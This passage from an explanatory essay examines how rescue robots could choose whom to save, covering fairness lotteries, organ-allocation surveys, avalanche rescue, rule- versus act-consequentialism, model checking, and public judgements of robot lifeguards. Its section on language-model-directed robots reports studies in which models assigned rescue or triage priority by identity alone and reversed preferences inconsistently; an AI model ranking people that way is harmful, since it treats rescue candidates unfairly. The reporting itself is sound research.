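To give everyone the same chance of survival, the robot would have to go to the girl about 80% of the time, and it would save fewer than half as many people as under the expected-benefit rule. Bradley suggests that Taurek relied on the principle of giving everyone the greatest equal chance. Applied to survival, that principle leads to the policy in the last row, which few people would find attractive.

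John Broome's article *Fairness* (1990) offers a better reason for drawing lots. Broome separates claims, which are duties owed to a particular person, from other reasons for giving somebody a good. Fairness requires us to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, giving it to neither would be perfectly fair but would waste it. A lottery is a compromise, because one person still gets nothing but both had a chance of getting the good.

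On this view, the girl's poor prospects reduce the good the robot can expect to do, but they needn't weaken her claim to its help, because she needs rescuing as much as Spooner does. Broome doesn't think fairness always outweighs other considerations, however, so a designer can weigh it against the expected loss of life from using a lottery. Tossing a coin between two people, instead of choosing the one with the larger rescue benefit, reduces the expected number of lives saved by half the difference between their benefits. In the river, the loss is 0.17 lives per accident, or 170 per thousand accidents. If the benefits were 0.50 and 0.49, it would be 0.005, or five per thousand.

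A robot could therefore draw lots only when the benefits are close. If it did so only when they differed by 0.05 or less, it would give up at most 25 expected rescues per thousand emergencies, and it probably couldn't tell those people's chances apart anyway. It would have to draw once and keep to the result, because drawing again every half second would make it switch back and forth between people.

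Spooner's shout complicates the case because he may be giving up his claim to rescue. If he is, fairness no longer requires the robot to give him a chance, and only the girl still has a claim. The remaining reason to save him is that his rescue is more likely to succeed. Some people would think this is enough, but the expected-benefit formula does not include his wishes.

The rule looks least fair when the same person has the lower chance every time. Suppose a robot can pull out most workers on a site 80% of the time, but a colleague who uses a heavy wheelchair only 60% of the time. If another worker is in equal danger at the same time, the robot will always leave the wheelchair user behind. The argument that everyone benefits from the policy in advance doesn't work for him, since he already knows he will have the lower chance. A lottery would give him a chance of being chosen, but a stronger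 robot arm would help him more, without depriving anyone else of rescue.

### How people share out livers

Surgeons face this conflict whenever there are more patients than organs. In *Distributing scarce livers*, Ubel and Loewenstein (1996) asked members of the public to distribute organs among patients with different chances of benefiting and to explain their decisions. Participants placed a very high value on giving everyone a chance, even if the organs would then save significantly fewer lives.

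A companion study, *Public perceptions of the importance of prognosis in allocating transplantable livers*, shows how strong this preference was. Prospective jurors in Pennsylvania had to divide livers among children grouped by prognosis, and the gap between the groups varied across versions of the survey. As the gap widened, fewer people divided the livers equally. But even when the prognoses differed by 60%, less than a quarter gave every liver to the group with the better chances.

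Suppose there are 100 livers for two groups of 100 children each, with survival chances of 80% and 20% after a transplant. Giving all the livers to the first group would save 80 children on average, and an equal split would save 50. A respondent who gave 70 livers to the first group and 30 to the second would save 62, in effect accepting 18 more deaths than necessary so that the second group had a chance.

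Some respondents may not have realised this. Ubel and Loewenstein found that people's willingness to use prognosis depended partly on whether they understood how to use it, and partly on whether they were thinking about individuals or groups. Rutgers' *Who Gets a Transplant Organ?* describes later experiments by the psychologist Gretchen Chapman and her colleagues that support the second point. People allocated kidneys less efficiently between two groups than among 12 individuals. Chapman thinks seeing groups makes people want to spread the organs around. A robot at a trench chooses among individuals, so the liver studies may overstate how much people would want it to share out its rescues.

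The reason for a poor prognosis may also matter. In *The Efficacy and Equity of Retransplantation*, some respondents learned that a blood marker explained the difference in prognosis between two groups of patients, and others learned that the group with the worse prognosis had already had a transplant. On average, respondents gave the group with the better prognosis 65.0% of the organs in the blood-marker version and 71.6% in the retransplant version. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.058), but respondents in the retransplant version were significantly less likely to want to ignore prognosis. This would fit Broome's view, because somebody who has already received a liver has had part of their claim satisfied.

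People don't seem to want choices based on need alone, either. *Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation* (2019) found little support for allocating livers solely by patients' risk while they wait, which would be the medical equivalent of rescuing the people at highest risk first.

None of this proves that a robot should draw lots. Persad (2017), in *Public Preferences About Fairness and the Ethics of Allocating Scarce Medical Interventions*, points out that if popular opinion settled such questions, a society that denied medicine to slaves could not have been mistaken. He adds that survey respondents try to work out what is right rather than look up what other people think. Still, the surveys show that many people who understand the numbers will resist a policy of always helping the patients with the best chances, so a designer who adopts such a policy should expect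 to have to explain it.

### Lives, years and injuries

So far, every rescue has counted equally. Under the expected-benefit rule, the robot maximises benefit, but designers have to decide what counts as benefit. They can express this decision by giving each person a weight *w*, so that the benefit of going to them is (*b* − *r*) × *w*.

If *w* is 1 for everyone whose life is in danger, the robot counts lives. Persad discusses counting years of life instead, which can change who gets help. He cites research on lung transplants, where giving both lungs to one patient can sometimes add more total years of life than giving one lung each to two patients, even though the second option saves more people.

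With the film's survival chances, a robot that counted expected years of life would choose Spooner over the girl in the river, even though she has more years ahead of her. Suppose she would live for another 70 years and Spooner for another 45. Her expected benefit is 0.11 × 70 = 7.7 years, and his is 0.45 × 45 ≈ 20 years. The robot would choose her only if Spooner had fewer than about 17 years left.

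A designer could instead give extra weight to the young because they have had less life so far. Persad defends a view like this, arguing that a 24-year-old who will die within a year is worse off than a 74-year-old who will die tomorrow, because reaching only 25 is worse than reaching 75. The system he and his colleagues propose gives the highest priority to children and adolescents. The robot would go to the girl only if her life had more than about four times the weight of Spooner's, since 0.45 divided by 0.11 is roughly 4.1. Someone who thinks the robot should have saved her has to either accept a weight that large or hold that her chance of rescue should matter less.

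Severity requires another set of weights. Spooner and the girl both face death, so severity doesn't distinguish them. But suppose he were trapped on the bank and certain to lose a foot unless the robot freed him, and the robot were certain to succeed if it tried. It should then go to the girl only if losing a foot is less than 11% as bad as dying.

People may also care about how badly off somebody is to begin with, apart from how much the robot can help. Ubel (1999), in *How stable are people's preferences for giving priority to severely ill patients?*, notes that earlier studies had suggested that people favour severely ill patients even when those patients benefit less from treatment. To test how stable this preference was, he asked prospective jurors to choose between severely ill patients who would improve a little and moderately ill patients who would improve considerably. The expected-benefit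 rule counts only the improvement, so a designer who agreed with the earlier respondents would have to add a weight for baseline risk. This would move the robot partway back towards highest-risk-first.

A practical advantage of counting lives is that the robot doesn't need to guess anyone's age. Age can still affect the choice indirectly, through *s*, because a child or a frail old man may be less likely to survive the rescue.

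### Signs of life under the snow

Skiers already carry avalanche transceivers, which can rank buried people by their chance of survival. Each transceiver sends out a radio signal, and after an avalanche, the survivors switch theirs to search mode to find the people under the snow. If several people are buried, someone has to decide whom to dig out first.

The Mammut Pulse, an avalanche transceiver sold from 2006 to 2017 according to BeaconReviews' *Mammut Pulse Avalanche Transceiver Review*, could follow a nearest-first rule or depart from it, depending on a setting. Mammut's *Reference Manual PULSE Barryvox* (2013) describes a basic profile for users with little training, which automatically selects the closest buried person. The advanced profile lets the rescuer choose from a list, where a heart symbol marks people showing signs of life. If there are too few rescuers to dig everyone out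 at once, the manual advises them to start with the people marked by a heart.

The buried person's transceiver senses slight body movements, such as breathing or a heartbeat, and radios the result to the rescuers' devices. Mammut's newer model works in much the same way over Bluetooth. Its *Barryvox S2 Extended Reference Manual* again recommends digging out the people with higher chances of survival first, but leaves the final decision to the rescuer.

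In the formula, the baseline risks are all close to 1, because everyone who stays buried long enough will die. The heart symbol is evidence about *s*, but how much it adds depends on how long people have been buried. Genswein, Macias and colleagues (2022) report in *AvaLife* that the chance of survival drops by about 70 percentage points in the first 35 minutes, and by almost 3 points a minute between the fifteenth and the thirty-fifth. So nearly nine in ten people are still alive after 15 minutes, with or without a heart symbol, and walking past a nearby person to reach someone with a symbol could easily be a mistake. After 35 minutes the symbol is much more useful, because most people without one are probably dead.

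The symbol can be missing even when someone is alive, because they have another kind of transceiver or carry theirs in a trouser pocket, where the sensor may not detect movement. Mammut classes these people's chances as unknown, so a rescuer who follows its advice will leave them until later, and this could happen every time for a reason unrelated to their condition. Mammut therefore strongly recommends relying on the symbol only when the whole group has compatible devices. PisteHors' *Mammut Pulse* reports that some professionals opposed giving searchers so much information, because it might be unreliable.

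*A concept for optimizing avalanche rescue strategies using a Monte Carlo simulation* (Reiweger, Genswein and colleagues, 2017) applies the expected-benefit rule to avalanche rescue. In its scenario, a single rescuer has dug out one person with no vital signs while another is still buried. The rescuer can try to resuscitate the first or start digging for the second. If the two victims' chances of survival are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected number of survivors is *p*₁ + *p*₂. To find the length of resuscitation that makes this sum largest, the researchers simulated every whole number of minutes from 0 to 30, with 10,000 runs for each.

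The existing guidelines disagreed sharply. The European Resuscitation Council recommended at least 20 minutes of resuscitation unless the patient's circulation returned sooner. A Canadian protocol called AvSORT recommended none at all for a patient who wasn't breathing despite a clear airway. Reiweger and colleagues estimate the first patient's chance after *t* minutes of resuscitation as

*p*₁ = *a* × (1 − e^(−0.07 × *t*^1.3))

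where *a* depends on how long the patient was under the snow. For 12 minutes, *a* is 0.62, so the chance is about 0.47 after ten minutes of resuscitation and 0.55 after fourteen. Suppose the rescuer then needs two minutes to find the other person and seven to dig them out. At a loss of 3 points a minute, the first ten minutes of resuscitation cost the buried person about 0.30, which is less than the first patient gains. The next four minutes cost about 0.12 and gain only 0.08. On this rough calculation, the rescuer should move on after about ten minutes, so both guidelines would be wrong for this patient. If the first patient was buried for 35 minutes, *a* is zero, and the rescuer should start digging at once.

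The same study shows how a search method can favour some victims before anyone knows who they are. Without a transceiver signal, rescuers push long probes into the snow, and deeper probing finds more people but takes longer. On a 5,000-square-metre avalanche, probing to 2.5 m found more than 90% of the simulated victims, though many had died by then. The average chance of survival was highest when rescuers probed to 1.9 m. On the first pass, probing only that deep would miss anyone buried further down, but it would let rescuers reach the others in time.

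Because rescuers on a mountain can't run 10,000 simulations, Genswein and colleagues turned their results into a short set of instructions. When there are several victims and too few rescuers, the rescuers should postpone digging for anyone buried 1.5 m deep or more, and limit resuscitation to six minutes for patients who aren't hypothermic. To find the depth limit, the researchers compared digging out the first person found with leaving them until after the second, and tested limits from 1 m to 3 m. Digging down 1.5 m takes about six minutes in soft snow but more than eleven in hard snow, so no single limit is best for every avalanche.

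## Fixed rules compared with case-by-case calculation

A rescuer who follows the avalanche researchers' short instructions does not compare outcomes on the mountain, although the researchers chose those instructions because they expected them to save the most people.

Even designers who care only about outcomes could give a robot a fixed rule, because what makes a rescue choice right is a separate question from what procedure the robot should follow.

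### Rules for people who care about consequences

Act-consequentialism holds that an act is permissible only if no alternative has better expected consequences. In its simplest version, according to *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, people also use this test to make everyday decisions, estimating the value of each option and choosing the best. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, reports that nearly all consequentialists reject the test as a decision procedure, whether or not they accept it as a standard of right and wrong.

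People often don't know all their options, what each might lead to, how good or bad the results would be, or how probable they are. The effort of finding out can outweigh the benefit of a better choice. Hooker imagines spending months choosing between two cheap bicycles, while walking to work takes him an extra 45 minutes a day. People in a hurry also miscalculate, and they tend to underestimate the harm their own plans do to others. Since everyone knows this, nobody could trust a neighbour who would steal whenever he had convinced himself it was for the best. Hooker concludes that consequentialists should mostly follow common-sense rules, such as those against stealing and lying.

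Some of these reasons apply to a robot more strongly than others. It has no interests of its own to favour, and it calculates quickly. But a robot can predict no better than a person whether Ben will look up from his phone, and people who work near it need to know what it will do.

Hooker goes further and defends rule-consequentialism, which uses rules to define what makes an act right. On this view, an act is permissible if the rules with the best consequences permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* names George Berkeley as arguably the first to hold it. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

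Suppose rescuing the nearest person first is the rule with the best consequences, and a robot following it goes to Ana when going to Ben would have done more good. A rule-consequentialist would say the robot made the right choice. An act-consequentialist might have installed the same rule for the same reason, but would say that the robot, though well designed, made the wrong choice.

### Rule-worship

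The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called this sort of obedience "rule worship". If a rule exists only to save people, following it defeats its purpose when breaking it would save more. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* sets out the related objection that it seems arbitrary for rule-consequentialists to justify rules by the good they produce but refuse to judge single acts in the same way.

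Hooker defends rule-consequentialism by comparing moral theories on how well they fit our convictions about right and wrong. If two fit equally well, he prefers the one that makes fewer assumptions. His argument doesn't start from a duty to do as much good as possible, so someone who accepts rule-consequentialism for this reason can consistently follow a rule even when breaking it would do more good. But this defence doesn't help designers who installed the nearest-first rule only to prevent falls.

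Defenders of fixed rules have a more practical reply, that the robot often can't tell when it is facing an exception. A case where Ben really is the better choice may produce the same sensor readings as one where a tracking error makes him seem so. If they instruct the robot to follow the rule unless breaking it would save more, it has to estimate and compare the results every time, which is the calculation they hoped to avoid.

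The reply weakens as the robot's estimates improve, and some exceptions are easy to detect even now. For example, if the nearest person has turned round and is walking away from the trench, a robot that still went to her would deserve Smart's complaint.

Designers could write such exceptions into the rule, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* lists the objection that rule utilitarianism "collapses into act utilitarianism". If the rule includes every exception that would save more people, it gives exactly the same result as a case-by-case calculation. One reply is that people couldn't learn such a long rule. But a robot can load ten thousand exceptions as easily as ten, so designers need another reason to limit the list. One is that they have to test each exception, and another is that bystanders can't anticipate the robot's behaviour if they would need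 to know the whole list.

### When estimates are noisy

The two procedures have different practical strengths.

| | Nearest-first rule | Expected-benefit calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast with any number of people | Fast with a few people, slow with many rescue orders to compare |
| Information | Positions, a map and a danger test | Baseline risk and chance of rescue for each person |
| Effect of errors | Small, unless the danger test is wrong | Can change the choice when two benefits are close |
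| Predictability | Bystanders can usually see who is nearest | Bystanders would need the robot's estimates |
| Inspection | Inspectors can check a short program and its danger test | Inspectors also have to check the probabilities |

Case-by-case calculation saves more people than a fixed rule if its estimates are good, and most designers would probably then accept its drawbacks. But it can save fewer people than the rule if the estimates are poor.

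Suppose a robot has time for one rescue and always faces one person nearby and one further off. In 800 of every 1,000 emergencies, the near person's rescue benefit is 0.7 and the far person's is 0.5. In the other 200, the figures are the other way round. Nearest-first prevents

800 × 0.7 + 200 × 0.5 = 660 falls

A robot that knew the true benefits would prevent 700. A real robot has to estimate them. If the errors in its two estimates are independent and follow a bell curve, then the more widely they spread, the more often the robot will give the higher estimate to the person who would benefit less.

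| Standard deviation of each estimate | Wrong choices | Falls prevented per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 700 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 684 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 652 |
| 0.3 | 32% | 636 |

The nearest-first rule picks the wrong person 20% of the time. Each wrong choice lowers the expected number of rescues by 0.2 under either procedure, so case-by-case calculation is worthwhile only if it errs less than 20% of the time. In this example, that holds as long as the standard deviation is below about 0.17.

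The calculating robot could do better if it also took into account that the near person is usually the right choice. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it should go to the far person only when her estimated benefit is at least 0.28 higher. It would then prevent about 668 falls, eight more than nearest-first. In effect, this robot follows nearest-first by default and breaks the rule on strong evidence. But its designers need to know how noisy its estimates are and how often the near person is the right choice. If they get these figures wrong, the robot may again do worse than nearest-first.

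### What designers can prove about a robot

Inspectors may read a short rule and still not foresee what it will lead to in every situation. Dennis and colleagues tried to work out the consequences for the 2014 rescue robot with model checking, in which software explores every possible run of a program and tests whether a stated property always holds.

They first rewrote the consequence engine as a simpler program. A designer gives it a score for how bad each outcome is and an order of priority over types of agent, in this case humans first and robots second. The engine keeps the available actions with the lowest total badness for humans, then narrows these to the ones least bad for the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal.

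The engine adds up the scores of all the humans, so it chooses one fall over two. But it never weighs the robot's score against theirs, so it would let the robot fall into the hole to spare a human a collision. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language can't express exceptions for outcomes that are particularly bad for the robot. They also note that a type can have a single member. A designer could therefore put one named person at the top of the list, and the robot would protect her before anyone else.

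A model checker needs a finite number of situations, so the researchers replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The researchers proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They couldn't prove that humans never fall into the hole, because some humans do fall. In some situations, the hole lies between the robot and a human about to step into it, so a robot driving straight toward her would fall in first.

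So they proved a weaker guarantee. If the robot has detected that a human is in danger and has a safe path to her, she never falls. This holds for both humans, which is odd because both may step towards the hole together and the robot can save only one. Whenever this happened, the hole blocked the robot's path to human 2, so the guarantee didn't cover her. The robot can't detect danger until a human has moved at least once. By then it has made its own first move, always to the same far corner, because that is the safe square closest to its goal.

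A second program, which calculates probabilities, showed how much this mattered. Human 1 never falls, and human 2 falls with a probability of 0.71875 (23/32). These figures are a poor guide to the physical robot, which couldn't cross its arena in one step. The engine gives both humans equal priority, but human 2 is worse off because the robot made a move towards the goal that seemed harmless at the time. An inspector who read only the order of priority would have missed this. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't avoid a move that leaves only bad options later, a limit that Dennis and colleagues acknowledge.

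They also tested the engine on its own, without a grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human falling, the robot falling, a human colliding and the robot colliding. That makes 65,536 possible cases. In all of them, the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did too.

This guarantee is stronger than any number of trials could give, but it covers only predicted outcomes. If the simulator wrongly predicts that Hana will walk into the manhole, the engine will apply its priorities correctly and still send the robot to the wrong person. Designers could similarly prove that an expected-benefit program always picks the largest total, but they would still have to check its probabilities by experiment.

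### Who makes the choice

A proof that the robot applies its designers' priorities suggests that the designers made the moral choice. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *This “Ethical Trap” is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, examined the publicity about a robot that tried to keep simulated humans out of a hole. They accept that computers make decisions, in the sense of choosing between options, but argue that a decision is ethical only if it is part of a process in which the agent develops ethical expertise. They conclude that any suggestion that the robot made ethical decisions was misleading.

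The A-robot fails this test because it kept no record of its choices. After losing both proxies in one run, it began the next having learned nothing from the failure. It is less clear whether a robot that could learn would pass, because even if it adjusted its scores after every failure, its designers would still have decided what counts as a failure.

The philosopher James Moor's classification, which Tolmeijer and colleagues describe, allows for a middle position. An explicit ethical agent uses moral premises that can be found in its program. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements, and only humans currently qualify. The A-robot is plausibly an explicit agent, because its program contains the premise that it should do what is least dangerous for the human. But it could not justify its choice to a relative of someone it failed to save, and only the people who built or used it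 could do so.

Their answer may depend on whether they consider one rescue or many. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, describes such machines as moral proxies, which make decisions on behalf of humans, and points out that it is often unclear which humans. A machine could stand in for its user, for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, or for the designers and regulators who control many such machines at once.

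In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Going to the second saves more people on average (1.5), but Thoma thinks many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. She finds this even clearer if the chance of saving the three is 34%, although the average is still higher than one, at 1.02.

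Now suppose a designer has to settle a hundred such choices at once, and each gamble has a 50% chance of success. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Thoma concludes that refusing the gamble would be unreasonably cautious. A machine should therefore sometimes choose the certain rescue if it stands in for an individual coordinator, but should maximise the expected number of rescues if it stands in for a designer with many machines.

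A hundred repetitions aren't always enough. With a 34% chance of success, a designer who always gambled would save fewer than 100 people in about 46% of series of 100 emergencies. Over 10,000 emergencies, the chance of doing worse than the certain option is still about 8%. Thoma also assumes that the emergencies are independent. If all the machines share a fault that makes them calculate a 50% chance when the true chance is 20%, they all take a bad gamble, and repetition doesn't correct the error.

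Machines that avoid risk will almost certainly save fewer people overall than machines that maximise the average number saved. But maximising machines will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and their users may feel responsible for a choice they would never have made. Maximising also gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Thoma leaves open which approach should prevail.

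The designers' perspective seems to suit rescue robots better, since designers settle many emergencies in advance. The argument about the four workers also supports it. Someone equally likely to be any of the four victims has a 25% chance of rescue if the centre always plays safe and a 37.5% chance if it always gambles. Even when the gamble has only a 34% chance of success, it gives her a 25.5% chance of rescue, slightly better than playing safe, however few emergencies there are.

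### Robots directed by language models

Some robots now get their plans from large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. If asked whom to rescue, the model will answer even if the robot's designers never wrote a rescue rule.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) tested this with an unfinished text. In it, a rescue robot says it assigns people low, medium or high priority, then begins to state the priority of a particular person, such as "a woman" or "an Australian person". The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each of the three endings. Some robot planners choose actions in this way, by taking the option the model rates as the most probable continuation.

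They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and a small open model, Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 rarely gave anyone a low priority, but did so with a probability of at least 0.7 for people described as white, atheist, able-bodied, "normal" or cisgender (not transgender). Mistral 7B's answers were more evenly spread, and it gave low priority more often, including to white, able-bodied, Indian, Kenyan and Buddhist people.

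Azeem and colleagues consider most of these results positive in one respect, because disasters tend to harm disabled, transgender and non-white people more. But the text contained nothing about how close anyone was, how much danger they were in or whether the robot could help, so the models were ranking people by identity alone, under an unwritten rule. Both models are now old, and the researchers asked about one person at a time, so the test doesn't show which of two people in view a current robot would choose.

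More recent tests have covered medical triage. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that language models did much better than older machine-learning methods at sorting emergency patients, but tended to avoid assigning the most urgent category. Many of the prominent models also favoured some demographic groups over others.

*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) reports a different weakness. Researchers asked six models, 200 times each, whether to treat a patient with ringing in the ear or one with an injured hand. Qwen chose the ear patient 199 times, although it had ranked the hand injury higher in a list of ten complaints. The researchers suggest that a model may use broad rules of thumb for a long list but reason more about hidden causes, such as a neurological problem, when comparing only two patients.

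A rescue robot with this weakness might prefer saving Ben to saving Ana, but prefer Ana to Ben once Cem comes into view. If the robot has time for only one rescue, neither the nearest-first rule nor the expected-benefit rule can cause this reversal, because Cem's arrival doesn't change the distance to Ana or Ben or the expected benefit of rescuing either of them.

Designers can also give a model written instructions about values. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced triage scenarios to test this, built around six attributes of a decision-maker: attention to protocol, fairness, aversion to risk, continuing care for current patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both injured, the thief more seriously. Without special instructions, the model treats the thief first because of his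 injuries, but when instructed to give weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first because he has more "moral merit".

The instruction is easy to read, but it doesn't tell an inspector how much worse the thief's injuries would have to be before the model treated him first. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) offers a way to make such trade-offs explicit by separating two ingredients of a triage decision. One is the probability that a patient needs emergency care. The other is a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to refer someone unnecessarily. If a missed emergency is *k* times as bad, and *p* is the probability of an emergency, the expected cost of sending the patient home is *p* × *k* and that of referring them is 1 − *p*. Referral is better when

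*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

With *k* at 9, the threshold is 0.1. The researchers used 1,248 variants of patient cases and asked the models for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, which let them infer *k* from a model's decisions. They also stated the trade-off in plain language in seven versions of the prompt, and examined applying a threshold outside the model instead.

Applying the rule outside the model looks promising for a rescue robot. The model could estimate from a camera image how likely Ben is to notice the trench, and a short formula that anyone can read would choose whom to save. The formula wouldn't remove bias from the estimates, but inspectors could compare the estimates with what people then do.

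### Copying a trusted medic

In the Moment, another DARPA programme, starts from human experts instead of a formula. DARPA (2022) announced it with the aim of measuring how closely algorithms match trusted human decision-makers in situations with no agreed right answer. Matt Turek, who managed the programme, defined difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers disagree, according to DARPA (2023). The programme compares an algorithm's choices with those of a particular person because an ordinary test would need a correct answer.

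Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes an alignment score for this comparison and a planned test of whether a higher score makes people more willing to hand decisions over. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the results for 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The researchers measured each person on four attributes:

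- how far they put patients who were to blame for the situation behind others
- how far they favoured members of their own unit
- how much weight they gave to their own safety
- whether they preferred to search for more casualties or stay with the ones they had

Participants then saw decisions by several algorithms, some closely matched to them and some not. When they had to choose between a matched algorithm and an unadjusted one, they delegated to the matched one 85% of the time. They also trusted an algorithm more if its decisions resembled their own, though the correlation was weak (about 0.23).

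In Thoma's terms, the programme treats the algorithm as a proxy for an individual medic. That makes it easier to say whose choice it is, but a medic's willingness to delegate doesn't show that the algorithm saves more people, or that the casualties would accept its priorities. Someone who favours her own unit may well trust an algorithm that does the same, but a wounded stranger has good reason not to. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, reports that the programme's second phase began in April 2025. The company's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes that phase as extending the work from triage to cybersecurity.

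## How people judge a robot's rescue choices

Combat medics are an unusual group for a rescue robot to copy, because most of the people it might save or leave behind are civilians. Psychologists have asked thousands of civilians to judge a robot's choices. Sundvall and colleagues studied whether it matters who caused the accident, which is not a factor in any of the rules described so far.

### The fisherman and the drunken boaters

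In their story, two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day. All three fall into the water and drift apart. A human or robot lifeguard has time to rescue either the fisherman or the two boaters. If the rescue is certain to work and anyone left in the water will drown, saving the boaters has a benefit of 2 and saving the fisherman has a benefit of 1, so under the expected-benefit rule, the lifeguard should save the boaters.

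In the first experiment, each participant read one of four versions, in which a human or robot lifeguard saved either the fisherman or the boaters. Participants rated their agreement with five statements, such as "The decision is morally acceptable", from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the ratings into an approval score. When the lifeguard was a robot, saving the fisherman scored 1.01 points higher than saving the boaters, or about 0.6 standard deviations. When the lifeguard was human, the difference was only 0.31 points, which could easily be due to chance.

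Six more randomised experiments varied the story, bringing the total to 3,752 participants.

| Participants | What the researchers varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 216 Finnish speakers, recruited through student mailing lists | Human or robot lifeguard | Participants preferred the robot to save the fisherman |
| 186 visitors to a Helsinki library | Android with independent thought, or drone that only follows its program | Only the android lost approval for saving the boaters |
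| 266 visitors to a Helsinki library | Android that only follows its program, or drone with independent thought | Both robots lost approval for saving the boaters |
| 446 English speakers online | One boater instead of two, of high or low social status | Participants strongly preferred saving the fisherman, whoever the lifeguard was |
| 912 English speakers online | Either the fisherman or the boaters drunk | Blame mattered more than numbers |
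| 811 Czech volunteers | The same, on a lake | Much the same |
| 915 English speakers online | Everyone drunk or everyone sober | Participants preferred saving the two |

The library experiments suggest that a robot's appearance and the description of its mind both affect how people judge it. The experiment with one boater tested whether participants had favoured the fisherman because motorboat owners sound rich. Status made a small difference, but the preference for the fisherman was strong either way.

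The first four experiments gave only weak evidence that people judge robots differently. In each of the first three, the difference had a *p*-value of about 0.04, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and in the fourth there was no clear difference. The last three experiments were much larger, and the researchers registered their plans for all three in advance.

Those later experiments separated the effect of blame from that of numbers by making the lone fisherman the drunk one in half of the stories. Each participant now rated how acceptable both possible rescues were, from 1 to 7. On average, saving the party at fault was rated 2.32 points lower than saving the innocent party in the English-speaking sample and 1.63 points lower in the Czech one. A robot was rated worst when it saved a drunk fisherman and left two sober boaters in the water. English speakers rated this 0.69 points lower than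 the same choice by a human, and Czechs 0.76 points lower.

When everyone was equally to blame or equally innocent, the preference reversed, and participants found it more acceptable to save the two. They rated the choice to save the fisherman 0.49 points lower when a robot made it than when a human did, but rated the choice to save the two about the same for both. So participants in the first experiment probably objected to a robot giving the lives of people who had caused the accident the same weight as the life of someone who hadn't, rather than to it counting lives at all.

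Participants might have wanted to protect the innocent or to punish the guilty. The story in which everyone is drunk indirectly tests this, because someone who wanted to punish drunk boaters should prefer to save one and leave two. Participants still preferred to save the two, so Sundvall and colleagues tentatively conclude that the wish to protect the innocent mattered more.

### What 19,000 Finns thought

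The researchers also put the robot version of the story on the website of Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, where about 19,000 people answered. In a second version, the motor failed and nobody was to blame. Respondents rated how acceptable each rescue would be, again from 1 to 7.

| Cause of the accident | Saving the fisherman | Saving the two boaters |
|---|---|---|
| Drunk boaters | 6.32 | 2.94 |
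| Motor failure | 4.93 | 5.10 |

When the boaters were drunk, 72.5% of respondents gave the highest rating to saving the fisherman, and 36.8% gave the lowest to saving the boaters. When the motor failed, respondents rated the two rescues almost equally, which is surprising if people want a robot to save as many people as possible.

But respondents rated how acceptable each rescue was rather than choosing between them. Someone who thinks the robot may save either party can give both rescues a 7, and in the motor-failure version more than a third of those who rated each rescue gave it a 7. The small gap might therefore mean that many people would allow either choice, even if they would prefer the robot to save two. The survey also had no random assignment, and it always presented the drunk version first, which may have influenced answers to the other.

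### How much difference the robot makes

Across the experiments, participants approved of the same decisions slightly less when robots made them than when humans did, by 0.17 standard deviations. The gap was 0.29 when the lifeguard saved the party at fault and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero, when the lifeguard saved the innocent party.

Sundvall and colleagues also estimated, on a standardised scale, how strongly innocence and numbers affected the ratings. Innocence had an effect of 1.46 for robots and 1.15 for humans, while saving two people instead of one had an effect of 0.93 for robots and 0.78 for humans. The difference between robots and humans in the effect of innocence was not significant under an alternative statistical model. People seem to want much the same choices from robot and human lifeguards, but they seem to judge robots more harshly for choosing otherwise.

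The researchers suggest several reasons. A human lifeguard has to make a distressing decision and may risk drowning, so readers may sympathise with her even if they think she chose badly. People may also expect a robot to be more rational, or think that using one is justified only if it makes better choices than a person would. The experiments did not test these explanations.

A designer who wanted the robot to follow these judgements could give each person a weight, as in the expected-benefit formula with weights. The fisherman's weight would have to be more than twice a boater's. Suppose an innocent person has a weight of 3 and a person at fault has a weight of 1. The robot thinks the boaters caused the crash with probability *q*, and otherwise the fisherman did. The two rescues then have these expected values:

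fisherman: 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

boaters: 2 × (*q* + 3(1 − *q*)) = 6 − 4*q*

The robot should go to the fisherman only if *q* is above 5/6, so it has to be more than 83% sure who was at fault. The lifeguard in the story saw the crash, but a robot that arrived a minute later would find three people in the water and might not know who caused it.

A designer also can't tell from the experiments how large the weight should be. With a weight of 3, the robot would leave the fisherman to save four drunk boaters. Participants might agree with that, but the researchers never put more than two people in the motorboat.

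### Acting and standing by

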